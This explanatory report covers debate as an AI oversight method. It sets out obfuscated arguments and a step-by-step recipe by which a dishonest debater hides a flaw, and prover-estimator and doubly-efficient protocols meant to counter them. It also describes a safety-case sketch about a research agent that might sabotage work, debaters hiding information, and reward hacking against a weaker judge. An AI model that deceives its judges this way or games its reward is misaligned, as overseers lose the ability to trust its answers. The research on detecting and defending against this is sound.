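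This risk was already known in theory. The proof by Irving and colleagues put no limit on the debaters' computing power, and Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best strategy might take more computation than any real debater has. Barnes and Christiano then observed, in debates between people, that a dishonest debater could often use ordinary language to construct an argument whose flaw neither side could find, and that this was hard to tell from honest play.

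### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose an argument is a tree that splits in two at every claim and has 1,024 leaves, one of which is false. A challenger who knows where the false leaf is can reach it in ten choices, as the referee did in the dispute over 1,024 steps. A challenger who guesses at each split must be right ten times in a row, which happens on average once in 1,024 debates. The other 1,023 debates end at a true leaf, so the judge correctly rules that the leaf is true and the dishonest debater wins.

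Repeating the debate is a poor remedy because a debater who guesses would need 3,067 debates for a 95% chance of reaching the false leaf at least once. Checking all 1,024 leaves in order would be quicker.

Recursion payments make guessing a worse option. With the numbers used earlier, a win earns 20 points and each choice deducts one, so ten guesses deduct 10 points for a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning 20. The honest debater would lose almost 10 points on average by guessing, so they would do better to stop, which leaves the argument unchallenged.

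Scoring the debaters' probabilities helps only slightly. At a random leaf, the honest debater can give the claim a 99.9% chance of being true, and the opponent 99.99%. Under the logarithmic rule, the honest debater scores slightly worse in the 1,023 debates that reach a true leaf and much better in the one that reaches the false leaf. The honest debater's average advantage is about 0.0013 per debate, compared with 0.086 in the earlier example, where the claim was 98% likely to be true.

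Guessing does work if a false conclusion requires many false leaves. If at least 100 of the 1,024 leaves would have to be false, a random path has about a one in ten chance of reaching one, and 30 debates have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge may be able to trust only robust arguments like this, or arguments small enough for a random search to find a single flaw.

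### A lie that shrinks as the search narrows

The prime-counting debate worked because the honest debater could count the primes in each half of the range. *Writeup* describes a harder version. The debaters can count exactly only in intervals of length C or less. For longer intervals, they have a rule of thumb whose errors average out to zero. They also happen to know that one interval of length N × C contains exactly *y* items.

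The dishonest debater claims that it contains *y* + *k*. To support this, they use the rule of thumb to estimate the two halves as *a* and *b*. The estimates fall short of the claimed total by

d = (y + k) − (a + b)

which is *k* on average. The dishonest debater adds half of *d* to each estimate, so the halves add up to the claimed total, and presents both as exact counts. Each is now too high by *k*/2 on average. The honest debater knows that the total is wrong but has only the same rule of thumb for the halves, so they have to pick one at random. The dishonest debater then splits that half in the same way.

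Suppose the long interval is 1,024 times the length the debaters can count, and the dishonest debater overstates the total by 8. If the rule of thumb is accurate, the excess in the disputed part is about 4 after one split, 2 after two and 1 after three. Counts are whole numbers, so from then on the extra item must be in one half or the other. Seven splits remain, and the honest debater guesses the correct half at all seven in only one of 128 debates. In the others, the dishonest debater's claim is correct by the time the interval is short enough to count.

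In general, each random choice eliminates about half of the remaining errors, so an argument with *k* errors is down to one after about log₂(*k*) choices. If the number of recursive steps is much larger than that, the honest debater will probably find no error at all. The argument in the example has eight errors, so only one is left after about three of the ten steps.

A larger lie is easier to catch. If the dishonest debater overstated the total by 1,024, every countable interval would have roughly one extra item, so a random search would probably find one. A bad rule of thumb also hurts the dishonest debater, because it puts too many items in some parts and too few in others, which creates more errors to find.

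### Splitting the possible factors of RSA-2048

Sometimes a debater can prove that something exists without being able to produce it. The dishonest debater can then divide the places where it might be into groups and claim that it isn't in any of them.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number is composite (not prime) by running a primality test, but finding its factors is much harder. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, use the same kind of example and note that nobody knows a polynomial-time method of factoring. The security of RSA encryption depends on factoring being hard.

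The debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater reports that a primality test found it composite, and supports the test with two claims:

1. A certain lemma is true.
2. The lemma implies that the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite.

The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
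2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

The split is simplest if it covers only numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048. Only the smaller prime factor is in that range, so exactly one of the two claims is false. The dishonest debater chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the factor is equally likely to be above or below X.

The dishonest debater again splits whichever half the honest debater disputes. The range contains about 2¹⁰²⁴ numbers, so narrowing it to one number takes about 1,024 splits, and a guesser has about one chance in 2¹⁰²⁴ of ending at the factor. A debater who could reliably choose the correct half would find the factor after those 1,024 choices, and so solve the factoring problem. The honest debater is certain that one of the claims is false but can't be expected to solve that problem.

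The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the primality test. They say that its proof contains a mistake and that they don't know which step is wrong. Each side now has an argument that the other says is flawed, and neither can point to the flaw.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. If nobody has found a mistake, that is evidence that there is none. Barnes also told Filan that the proof is fairly short, so a judge might have someone check all of it. For longer proofs, the lack of a known mistake is weaker evidence, since mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

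### A recipe in formal logic

A second construction uses only propositions that neither debater knows to be true or false. In formal logic, "A implies F" is false only if A is true and F is false.

Let F be the false claim that the dishonest debater has to defend. They choose a proposition A that has a 50% chance of being true, and make two claims:

- (1) A
- (2) A implies F

If both were true, F would follow. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false. If A is false, it is (1), and if A is true, it is (2), so each has a 50% chance of being false.

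The dishonest debater then defends each claim with two more, using new propositions B and C that also have a 50% chance of being true:

- (1.1) B implies A
- (1.2) (B implies A) implies A
- (2.1) C implies (A implies F)
- (2.2) (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F)

The table covers all eight combinations of A, B and C.

| A | B | C | (1.1) | (1.2) | (2.1) | (2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
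| true | either | true | true | true | **false** | true |
| true | either | false | true | true | true | **false** |
| false | true | either | **false** | true | true | true |
| false | false | either | true | **false** | true | true |

If A is true, (1.1) and (1.2) are true whatever B is, and "A implies F" is false. So (2.1) is true only if C is false, and (2.2) only if C is true. If A is false, (2.1) and (2.2) are both true whatever C is, and which of (1.1) and (1.2) is false depends on B.

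Every row contains exactly one false sub-claim. If A, B and C are independent, the rows are equally likely, so each of the four sub-claims has a 75% chance of being true. At any depth, a true claim splits into two true ones, and a false claim splits into one true and one false. Ten rounds of splitting, with a new proposition for each split, produce 1,024 leaves, one of which is false. Each leaf is 99.9% likely to be true, and the debaters can't tell which one is false.

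The dishonest debater benefits from not knowing whether A, B and C are true. If it did know, and the debaters are copies of one model, the honest debater would know too and could follow the false branch to the end.

A judge would probably find "(B implies A) implies A" strange, so Barnes and Christiano give a procedure for doing the same thing in ordinary language:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
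2. Find a related sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Make sure the sub-claim is strong enough to support your answer if you assume it when it is in fact false.
4. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would claim.
5. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies your answer, then repeat the procedure.

In the logical version, "B implies A" meets the second condition exactly. It is certainly true if A is true, and has a 50% chance of being true if A is false. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected many false claims to use as assumptions. With enough of these, the debater can easily make a case for a false conclusion.

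### Argument trees for physics questions

Barnes and Christiano wrote argument trees for puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node is a sub-question with an honest and a dishonest answer. In one tree, "yes" answers to the first two sub-questions are supposed to show that something speeds up. The argument is flawed wherever the answers below a question don't support the answer to it, or where a dishonest answer is clearly worse than the honest one.

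They saw no easy way to find the flaw except to look at every node. At the early forks, they couldn't tell which half of the tree contained it. As far as they could tell, someone could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

A reader who looked at the honest debater's probabilities in the tree about the ball found that the debater had doubted each part of the argument equally, as if they knew only that the conclusion was false. The debater knew enough physics to get the right answer, but this knowledge didn't help them decide where to object.

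The honest trees weren't much easier to judge. As described earlier, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf to favour the honest debater. That makes a sound argument hard to tell from an obfuscated one. If one leaf in a tree of 1,024 is false and the judge can't tell which, each leaf is still 99.9% likely to be true, so even a judge who demanded 99% confidence would accept any of them.

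A long honest argument can also contain a weak step. The honest debater's argument tree for a puzzle called "Three bergs" had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. Its writer hadn't thought carefully enough about which Wikipedia quotes would be available to support one node, and expected the honest debater to lose if the judge ruled on it. The debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including gravity and the buoyancy from water and air.

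The tactic also works without the structured rules. Barnes and Christiano give examples from free-text debates, including one where one debater explains and the other asks questions. It is less clear how much the tactic helps the dishonest debater in free-text debates, since they can already evade questions or misinterpret the other side.

### What debaters with limited computation can establish

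The researchers had hoped that AI systems would have compact ways of thinking about exponentially long arguments and could spell out whichever part the judge needed to see.

Barnes and Christiano came to think this was too optimistic, so they concluded that debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only what is in MA.

MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, who is powerful but may lie, writes a single proof. Arthur has only polynomial time to check it, though he may toss coins to decide what to check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* defines the class by two requirements. If the correct answer is "yes", Arthur must accept some proof more than two-thirds of the time. If it is "no", he must accept any given proof less than one-third of the time. Arthur can make mistakes as rare as he likes by repeating the check and taking the majority result.

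The paper also defines a version in which the checker can consult human judgement. In this version, the proof is a proposed solution, such as a plan. People can verify the solution by making a manageable number of judgements about a written argument that it will work. The argument may be long, but someone must be able to write it all down.

Debaters who can search an argument's whole tree of claims can find a mistake by reading through it. A tree that splits in two at each of 20 levels has about a million leaves, which a computer can search. With 300 levels, it has more leaves than there are atoms in the observable universe. Without a shortcut to the flaw, the honest debater can only guess where it is, and the judge can't tell an obfuscated argument from a sound one.

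Debate can still save the judge work within this limit, because the debaters may check a million steps and show the judge only one. But the arguments that debate can verify may have to be small compared with the computation used to train the debaters. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small enough or robust enough for debate to verify.

They also thought the limit had caused serious problems in the debates between people. An expert can often be justifiably 90% confident in a claim without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument whose every step a layperson could check. The expert uses concepts that make the reasoning much shorter, and may trust them from experience. Without them, the argument becomes long and unfamiliar, and the expert may no longer be able to see where a rival argument goes wrong.

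Barnes gave Filan the example of an AI system that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. In principle, the system could claim a number of successes for each half of the training data and invite its opponent to dispute one of the figures. In practice, an efficient model won't store how the rule performed on each example, so the opponent has nothing to guide its choice of which figure to dispute.

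The problem also affects iterated amplification, a related method that trains a model to imitate a person who can pass sub-questions to copies of the model. In that method, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a breakdown of a question that includes sub-questions the model can't answer. Telling a bad breakdown from a good one may require expanding the whole tree of sub-questions.

### Objections and replies

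A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that both debaters start by writing out a detailed argument in language the judge can understand. Each would read the other's argument and could then quote short passages from it. The honest debater would find a contradiction or an unsupported statement, and the dishonest debater would have to produce the sentences that supported the statement.

The authors replied that checking one disputed step works and is close to how they imagined running debates in practice. But the method is limited to arguments short enough to write down, which restricts it to the complexity class MA.

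Another reader proposed starting a debate about whether the dishonest argument is obfuscated. The authors agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater might be unable to justify the suspicion. For example, an experienced physicist may feel that one approach to a problem will get messy and another will stay clean. If that feeling comes from having solved many problems, the physicist may have no chain of steps to show the judge.

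Honest arguments can show both of the possible signs of obfuscation that Barnes and Christiano considered. The first is that the argument doesn't match the reasons anyone would actually have for believing the conclusion. Honest debaters also give arguments that differ from their own reasoning, because they have to spell out steps they normally skip by intuition. The second is that the argument is long and depends on every step being right, which is also true of many honest arguments.

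Barnes told Filan that she might notice something suspicious in a debate about mechanics, because she knows that arguments from energy are generally simpler than arguments from forces, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable strategy looked like. A judge will often be in that position. The argument only has to look normal to the judge, so an expert who finds it suspicious still has to explain why.

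### How strong the evidence is

The physics trees show that people who knew the subject could write arguments in which they themselves saw no easy way to find the flaw, but not that other experts would have the same trouble. When a reader asked whether anyone had shown the transcripts to other experts, the authors answered that they had not done so systematically and would be excited to see such experiments.

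Barnes was equally cautious in 2021, when she told Filan that the team had not robustly shown that the strategy works. They had come up with a number of these arguments, "eyeballed them" and judged that someone could get good at producing more with practice. She felt pessimistic about the problem but didn't think other people should necessarily be convinced.

A test with people could also underestimate the danger. The authors noted that AI models might be able to use the strategy even if humans aren't naturally good at it, so the question would remain open even if human debaters failed to fool other experts.

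Later work nevertheless treats the problem as central. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who propose a protocol to reduce the problem, say that obfuscation emerged naturally in the earlier experiments and is likely to recur in some settings. The water-pipe debate fits that description, but it is a single case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists obfuscated arguments among the remaining problems with debate and describes how to avoid them as an active area of research.

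*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls such arguments the main way debate could fail to reproduce the result of a full examination. Someone who expanded the whole argument would eventually reach the false step.

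## Protocols designed to survive hidden flaws

Under the rules described so far, an honest debater who knows that a long argument is wrong but can't find the flaw usually loses. To prevent this, researchers have proposed either admitting only arguments that an honest opponent can check in full or letting the opponent win without finding the flaw.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* takes the first approach. Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob names one she got wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

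The method is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. For an argument of T steps, each honest debater needs computing time proportional to T log T, where the log T factor covers keeping track of the place in the computation. Unlimited computing power doesn't help a liar, because Bob can find a wrong step by doing the same T steps himself.

The dishonest argument about RSA-2048 fails under these rules. Alice would have to write out a check of about 2¹⁰²⁴ candidate factors to show step by step that the number has none. The honest debater only has to write out a primality test and the proof that it works.

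But honest arguments have to fit within the same limit. Alice must be able to carry out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to check it, and Bob must be able to check all of it. An expert's hunch doesn't qualify, and neither does a conclusion that rests on a tree of 300 levels. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an AI system that writes a large change to a program would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, including the pieces nobody disputes. The later result by Brown-Cohen and colleagues on how few bits a judge has to read doesn't remove this limit, because it assumes all-powerful debaters.

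The 2023 paper also covers steps on which people disagree. In its example, a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Alice searches for studies, excludes those with clear flaws in their methods and analyses the rest, giving a reason for each decision. People may disagree about whether a flaw is clear, so she also estimates how likely a person is to agree with her. If she says 75% and Bob objects, human raters judge only that decision, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%.

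Small errors in these estimates can add up over a long argument, so the guarantee uses a number K to bound their effect. If the probabilities of the individual judgements are off by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer is off by at most K times that amount. The judge needs a number of human judgements proportional to K². In the worst case, K is about as large as T, the number of steps in the argument. The judge saves work only if K is well below the square root of T, which is 1,000 for an argument of a million steps.

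The number of judgements can be large even when K is small. With K = 1 and the constants in the published proof, the judge draws nearly 20 million samples to settle one objection. A working system may need far fewer, because constants in proofs are often much larger than necessary, but the theorem shows only that the number doesn't grow with T.

People make these judgements only during training. When someone later uses the system, Alice and Bob still debate, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

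### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Recursive debate can handle arguments too long to write out. In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep this advantage but change the debaters' roles. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims and picks which one to examine next. Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely the sub-claims are to be true.

In the version of July 2026, a debate runs as follows.

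1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw then produces a yes or a no with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
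4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each sub-claim true or false, and a fixed rule works out whether the larger claim would then be true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that sub-claim as the new claim.
6. At a leaf, Alice again says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the judge rules on the claim. Alice gains or loses the difference between Bob's probability and the ruling, which counts as 1 for true and 0 for false.

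The debate between Alice and Bob is zero-sum. Step 4 tests only whether Bob's probabilities are consistent with each other, not whether any claim is true. At the leaf, a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the facts the claim rests on, so Alice can't adjust them to suit the dispute.

The ruling at the leaf counts most. Each earlier round counts less than the one after it by a factor of ρ (rho), so the reward for Alice's opening answer counts least.

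### An example with ten ranges

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Bob runs a primality test and finds that the number is composite, so he gives her answer a probability of 0%. The random draw is then certain to go against her, and she earns nothing.

Alice then splits the numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048 again, this time into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a prime factor. Exactly one of these ten sub-claims is false, and neither debater has any idea which.

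Bob says that exactly one of the ten sub-claims is false, and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. Each is therefore 90% likely to be true, but they cannot all be true, which agrees with the 0% he gave at the start. He has to give probabilities for combinations of sub-claims because, if he treated the ten as independent, the chance that all were true would be about 35%. Alice could then have profited by saying that his 0% was too low.

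Alice picks a range. To keep the example short, suppose the judge can search the whole range. The table shows what Alice gains or loses from the judge's ruling.

| What Alice says about Bob's 90% | No factor in the range (9 times in 10) | Factor in the range (1 time in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| About right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Too high | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0 |

Alice doesn't know where the factor is, so she gains nothing on average whatever she says. Bob doesn't know either, but he doesn't need to. If Alice had answered truthfully that RSA-2048 is composite, she would have earned the reward for her opening answer. Under the earlier rules, Bob would have had to pick a range to dispute, and nine times in ten the judge would have found no factor there and ruled for Alice.

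If the range is too large to search, Alice can split it into ten again. Bob then says there is a 90% chance that all ten new sub-claims are true, and a 1% chance for each sub-claim that it is the only false one. So each new sub-claim is 99% likely to be true, and Alice still can't gain on average by guessing.

### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee depends on a condition called stability. Suppose a claim is broken down into several sub-claims, and someone's answer to each has a probability of at most ε (epsilon) of being wrong. The breakdown is ρ-stable at that claim if, for every ε and however the errors are related, these answers lead to the wrong verdict on the claim with a probability of at most ρ × ε. An argument is ρ-stable if this holds at every claim the debate might reach.

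The theorem has one part about honest provers, called completeness, and one about dishonest provers, called soundness. In both, d is the number of times the debate breaks a claim down.

For completeness, suppose that Alice has a strategy that correctly answers the question and every sub-claim that could come up, on all but a fraction γ (gamma) of the questions. Suppose also that her arguments are ρ-stable on all but a fraction γ. She can then play so that, on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, her average payoff is at least

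1 / ρ^(d+1)

whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

Soundness doesn't require stability. For any strategy Alice uses and any small allowance η (eta), some estimator of limited size keeps her average payoff over all the questions to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

A prover who always lies can therefore earn no more than η on average.

The completeness argument supposes that Bob lies about the main claim. Either he keeps lying until the judge contradicts him at a leaf, or he switches to the truth earlier and contradicts himself. Stability prevents him from splitting one large lie into errors across many sub-claims, each too small to be penalized much. Because later rounds count for more, he loses more when Alice exposes him than he gained before.

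The soundness proof constructs an estimator whose probabilities Alice can't tell from the truth. The estimator starts with equal probabilities for everything and is corrected whenever a test that Alice could run distinguishes its answers from the true ones. The proof shows that it needs only a limited number of corrections. But nobody could carry out this construction, because each correction requires the true answers, and finding those takes exponential computation. The theorem therefore shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but training has to find one.

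The bound on the estimator's size also grows quickly with q, the number of sub-claims in each breakdown, because it contains the factor 2^(3q). This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for the ten ranges in the example. The paper treats q as a small constant.

They then ask what happens if training leads to an equilibrium in which Alice settles on a strategy and Bob responds to it as well as he can. With ρ = 4 and two rounds of breaking claims down, Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly in every such equilibrium, provided that stability and her ability to answer the sub-claims each fail on at most one question in 6,400. The result concerns Alice's accuracy over many questions, and in any single debate the payoffs can favour the wrong side.

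An earlier preprint contained an error in its main theorem, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed. They are listed as authors on the July 2026 version. The earlier preprint also defined stability differently. The old definition used the probability of each sub-claim given the answers to the others, whereas the new one uses each sub-claim's overall probability, which Bob also carries into the next round.

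### A majority of trials and a chain of steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most published studies show a drug to be effective. Suppose eight of 12 studies show this. The claim becomes false if two of the eight turn out to be wrong. To deny the claim without contradicting himself, an estimator has to say that two of the eight are wrong, so he must give them a 25% chance of being wrong on average. He gives the main claim a 100% chance of being false, which is four times as high, so the argument is stable with ρ = 4. When Alice picks one of the studies and the judge finds nothing wrong with it, she gains 0.25. With 1,200 studies, of which 800 are favourable, ρ is still 4.

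Suppose a derivation has ten steps, all correct, and one wrong step would be enough to ruin the conclusion. An estimator can deny the conclusion by saying that exactly one step is wrong and giving each a 10% chance of being that step. Its estimate for the conclusion is then off by 100 percentage points while its estimate for each step is off by only 10, a ratio of 10. Any breakdown into q sub-claims is stable with ρ = q, because if each answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can't exceed q × ε. A derivation that needs every step to be right isn't stable for any smaller ρ, so it meets the stability condition only in a form that gives no advantage.

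This can make lying profitable for the estimator. Suppose an honest derivation has 100 steps, in ten groups of ten, and the organisers set ρ to 4. An honest Bob pays Alice 1/4³, or about 0.016. A dishonest Bob says that the conclusion is certainly false, that exactly one of the 100 steps is wrong, and that each is 99% likely to be right. His probabilities are consistent at every level. Alice picks a step, says that 99% is too low, and gains 0.01 when the judge finds the step correct. Bob has paid less by lying, even though Alice made no mistake. Setting ρ to 10 makes honesty the better choice for him but reduces Alice's guaranteed payoff to 0.001.

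Halving doesn't help. A correct 1,024-step derivation can be halved ten times, and each split has ρ = 2, so the guaranteed payoff is 1/2¹¹, or 1 in 2,048. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an ordinary recursive debate in which Bob guesses at random gives a difference of about 1 in 1,024 between honest and dishonest provers. In either case, training would need roughly a thousand debates or more to learn anything from the difference.

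The protocol can't distinguish a correct but unstable argument from an obfuscated one, so it treats them the same way. Alice can still win if she finds one stable argument for the same conclusion. In the software example, she might supply many tests of the code so that her case doesn't depend on any one of them. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking the proofs in Lean, a language for writing machine-checkable proofs, and using prover-estimator debate for less exact claims.

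In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post about the original version, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims at the leaves. The construction takes majority votes, John von Neumann's method for correcting errors. Someone still has to know that the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell.

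Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use a similar condition in *How to Avoid Debate*, which removes one of the debaters. They object that debate assumes two equally able AI models, at least one of which is truthful. Instead, they have a single untrusted prover convince the judge of the answer to a computation that relies on many human judgements. Their main protocols work if the answer stays the same when a small fraction of those judgements change. If the answer tolerates changes in 10% of them, the most efficient of these protocols needs about ten spot checks, up to a constant factor.

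They also cite a proof that no such method works for every computation. If the result depends on every judgement being right, a judge facing one prover has to check them all. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge can avoid this because an honest opponent has checked every step and can name the wrong one. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more tolerant of error by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. That helps when human judgements are unreliable, but not when a derivation contains a definite mistake nobody has found.

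### Whether this solves the original problem

Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, commented under the authors' post. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether such arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She also found the phrase "avoiding" obfuscation in the paper's title a little misleading. The July 2026 version keeps the title, though its abstract describes the protocol only as mitigating the problem.

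Barnes's main objection was that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post. The problem there was how a judge could tell certain long, honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge could already avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then reject many good ones. In her terms, the problem was always completeness, and the new protocol achieves completeness by assuming stable arguments.

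Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the UK AI Security Institute's safety-case sketch, asked why she didn't consider the result more important. He suspected that most people who knew of obfuscated arguments hadn't realised that these arguments threaten only completeness, and that the paper should change their views considerably. The two positions are compatible. The paper proves that a judge can reject obfuscated arguments without rejecting everything, which is more than Barnes and Christiano had in 2020, but it doesn't recover the honest arguments that gave them trouble.

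Barnes saw two remaining hopes. One was that the problem rarely comes up in practice, either because such arguments are hard to construct or because there is usually a short, stable argument for anything the debaters know. She thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments should have relied more on independent lines of evidence. The other was a protocol that could reveal whether the debaters would have noticed a flaw. They would probably notice a false lemma in the proof of a primality test, because they understand the mathematics, but they have no such knowledge about which range contains a factor.

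Irving agreed with her comment and said that his team wanted more experiments with people and datasets designed to expose obfuscated arguments. He thought most experiments since the original ones had been too weak to detect the problem. Pfau proposed asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the debaters able to see the proof but not the judge. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau added that it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in that case.

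Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the RSA example, she would pick the range that contains the factor, say that Bob's 90% is too high, and gain 0.9. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters can use the same knowledge and methods, as two copies of one model might, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or the information she works from. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, the guarantee no longer holds.

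Charlie Steiner asked about judges with a consistent bias, such as finding negatively worded claims improbable. Alice chooses the wording of the sub-claims, so she could force Bob either to disagree with the judge or to contradict himself. Irving answered that a full examination of the argument has to give a safe result despite some human error, and that, separately, training by debate has to reproduce such a result. A consistent bias can undermine the full examination itself, and no way of shortening the examination will fix that.

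### The protocol's place in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The company trains the agent through debate and then argues four points: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate means it is mostly honest, it will stay honest while in use, and the company can tolerate the remaining errors.

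Prover-estimator debate could support the second point. If a dishonest agent could win with obfuscated arguments, skill at debate would be little evidence of honesty. The theorem gives the company reason to expect honesty when training has reached an equilibrium and stable arguments can support the agent's work. It also offers a partial check, because Alice's average payoff falls below a known level if she often answers wrongly and Bob plays well.

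Brown-Cohen and colleagues present the protocol as a contribution to the theoretical side of such a case and write that the sketch "has a lot more holes to fill". They mention consistent human errors and the possibility that debaters hide information in their sub-claims. Replying to Steiner, Irving adds a worry about the sketch's own setting, in which companies plan to use methods like debate to supervise AI systems that do safety research. People like to believe that a new safety scheme will work, and a debater could learn to exploit that consistent bias.

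### A first attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover and the estimator. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct. Both players began as copies of the same Llama model, with one billion parameters in the main experiment and three and eight billion in others. Larger commercial models stood in for the judge and ruled on the leaves by majority vote over several checks.

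The researchers updated the estimator after every batch of debates, using the squared difference between its probabilities and the judge's rulings. They updated the prover once every five batches, which gave the estimator time to respond to each change. The paper on the protocol recommends such a schedule. But the researchers trained the estimator only to give accurate probabilities, whereas in the theory it plays directly against the prover for the same payoff.

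Neither the estimator nor the prover clearly improved. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6, and its errors varied widely between batches. An accuracy of 0.6 is weak, because an estimator that called every sub-claim true would reach it if 60% of them were true. The smallest prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. With the larger models, the estimator's errors still fluctuated and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The largest took four days to train for 120 rounds of updates.

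A sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model shows some of what went wrong. The prover's first sub-claim didn't represent the main claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although it was given the passage. When sub-claims are this disconnected, a ruling at the leaf provides little evidence about the original answer, so neither model gets a useful training signal.

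Guan and Hou conclude that incentives which favour honesty in theory don't necessarily produce it in training, and that small scale doesn't fully explain the failure. But their experiment can't clearly separate the effect of scale from that of the incentives. They list the small models and limited computing power among the likely causes, and the prover was too weak to break a claim into sensible parts, which the theory assumes it can do.

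The experiment also didn't test the protocol on hidden flaws, the problem it was designed for. Guan and Hou kept the trees shallow to save computation, which excluded the long chains of dependent sub-claims where a flaw is hard to find. They included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws and didn't measure obfuscation. They propose testing for obfuscation later, once the estimator gives reliable probabilities and the prover's sub-claims fit together.

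## AI debaters on mathematics and whether pointed objections help the judge

Guan and Hou's models were too weak to break a claim into sensible parts. Other experiments from 2026 used stronger models and a much simpler debate. One model writes a complete solution to a problem, another writes a critique of it, and a judge, usually a weaker model, decides whether the solution is right. The critic can object to a particular step or to the whole solution, or it can bluff. Since no rule requires the critic to focus on one step, the dispute narrows only if the critic chooses to do so.

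Competition mathematics suits these experiments because each problem has a known answer. Researchers can hide the answers during training and use them afterwards to check the judge.

### Competition problems with a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google DeepMind model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains one model using another model's verdicts as the reward. The model in training tends to find and exploit the judge's systematic errors, so its reward rises while its work gets worse, a problem called reward hacking.

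One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both debaters. It wrote a solution ending in a final answer as Alice, then read that solution and wrote a critique as Bob. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. It read the problem, the solution and the critique, but not the debaters' private reasoning, and decided whether Alice's final answer was correct. It judged each debate eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, she got a reward of 0.75 and Bob got 0.25.

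Working alone, the judge solved about 67% of the problems kept out of training. Alice started slightly below that and soon passed it.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who saw only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who saw the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of the true answers. The gain is only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, but without one it fell while the judge's approval kept rising. On tasks without known answers, developers couldn't see when accuracy had peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

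The comparison combines three training runs without a critic and four with a critic. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they note that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

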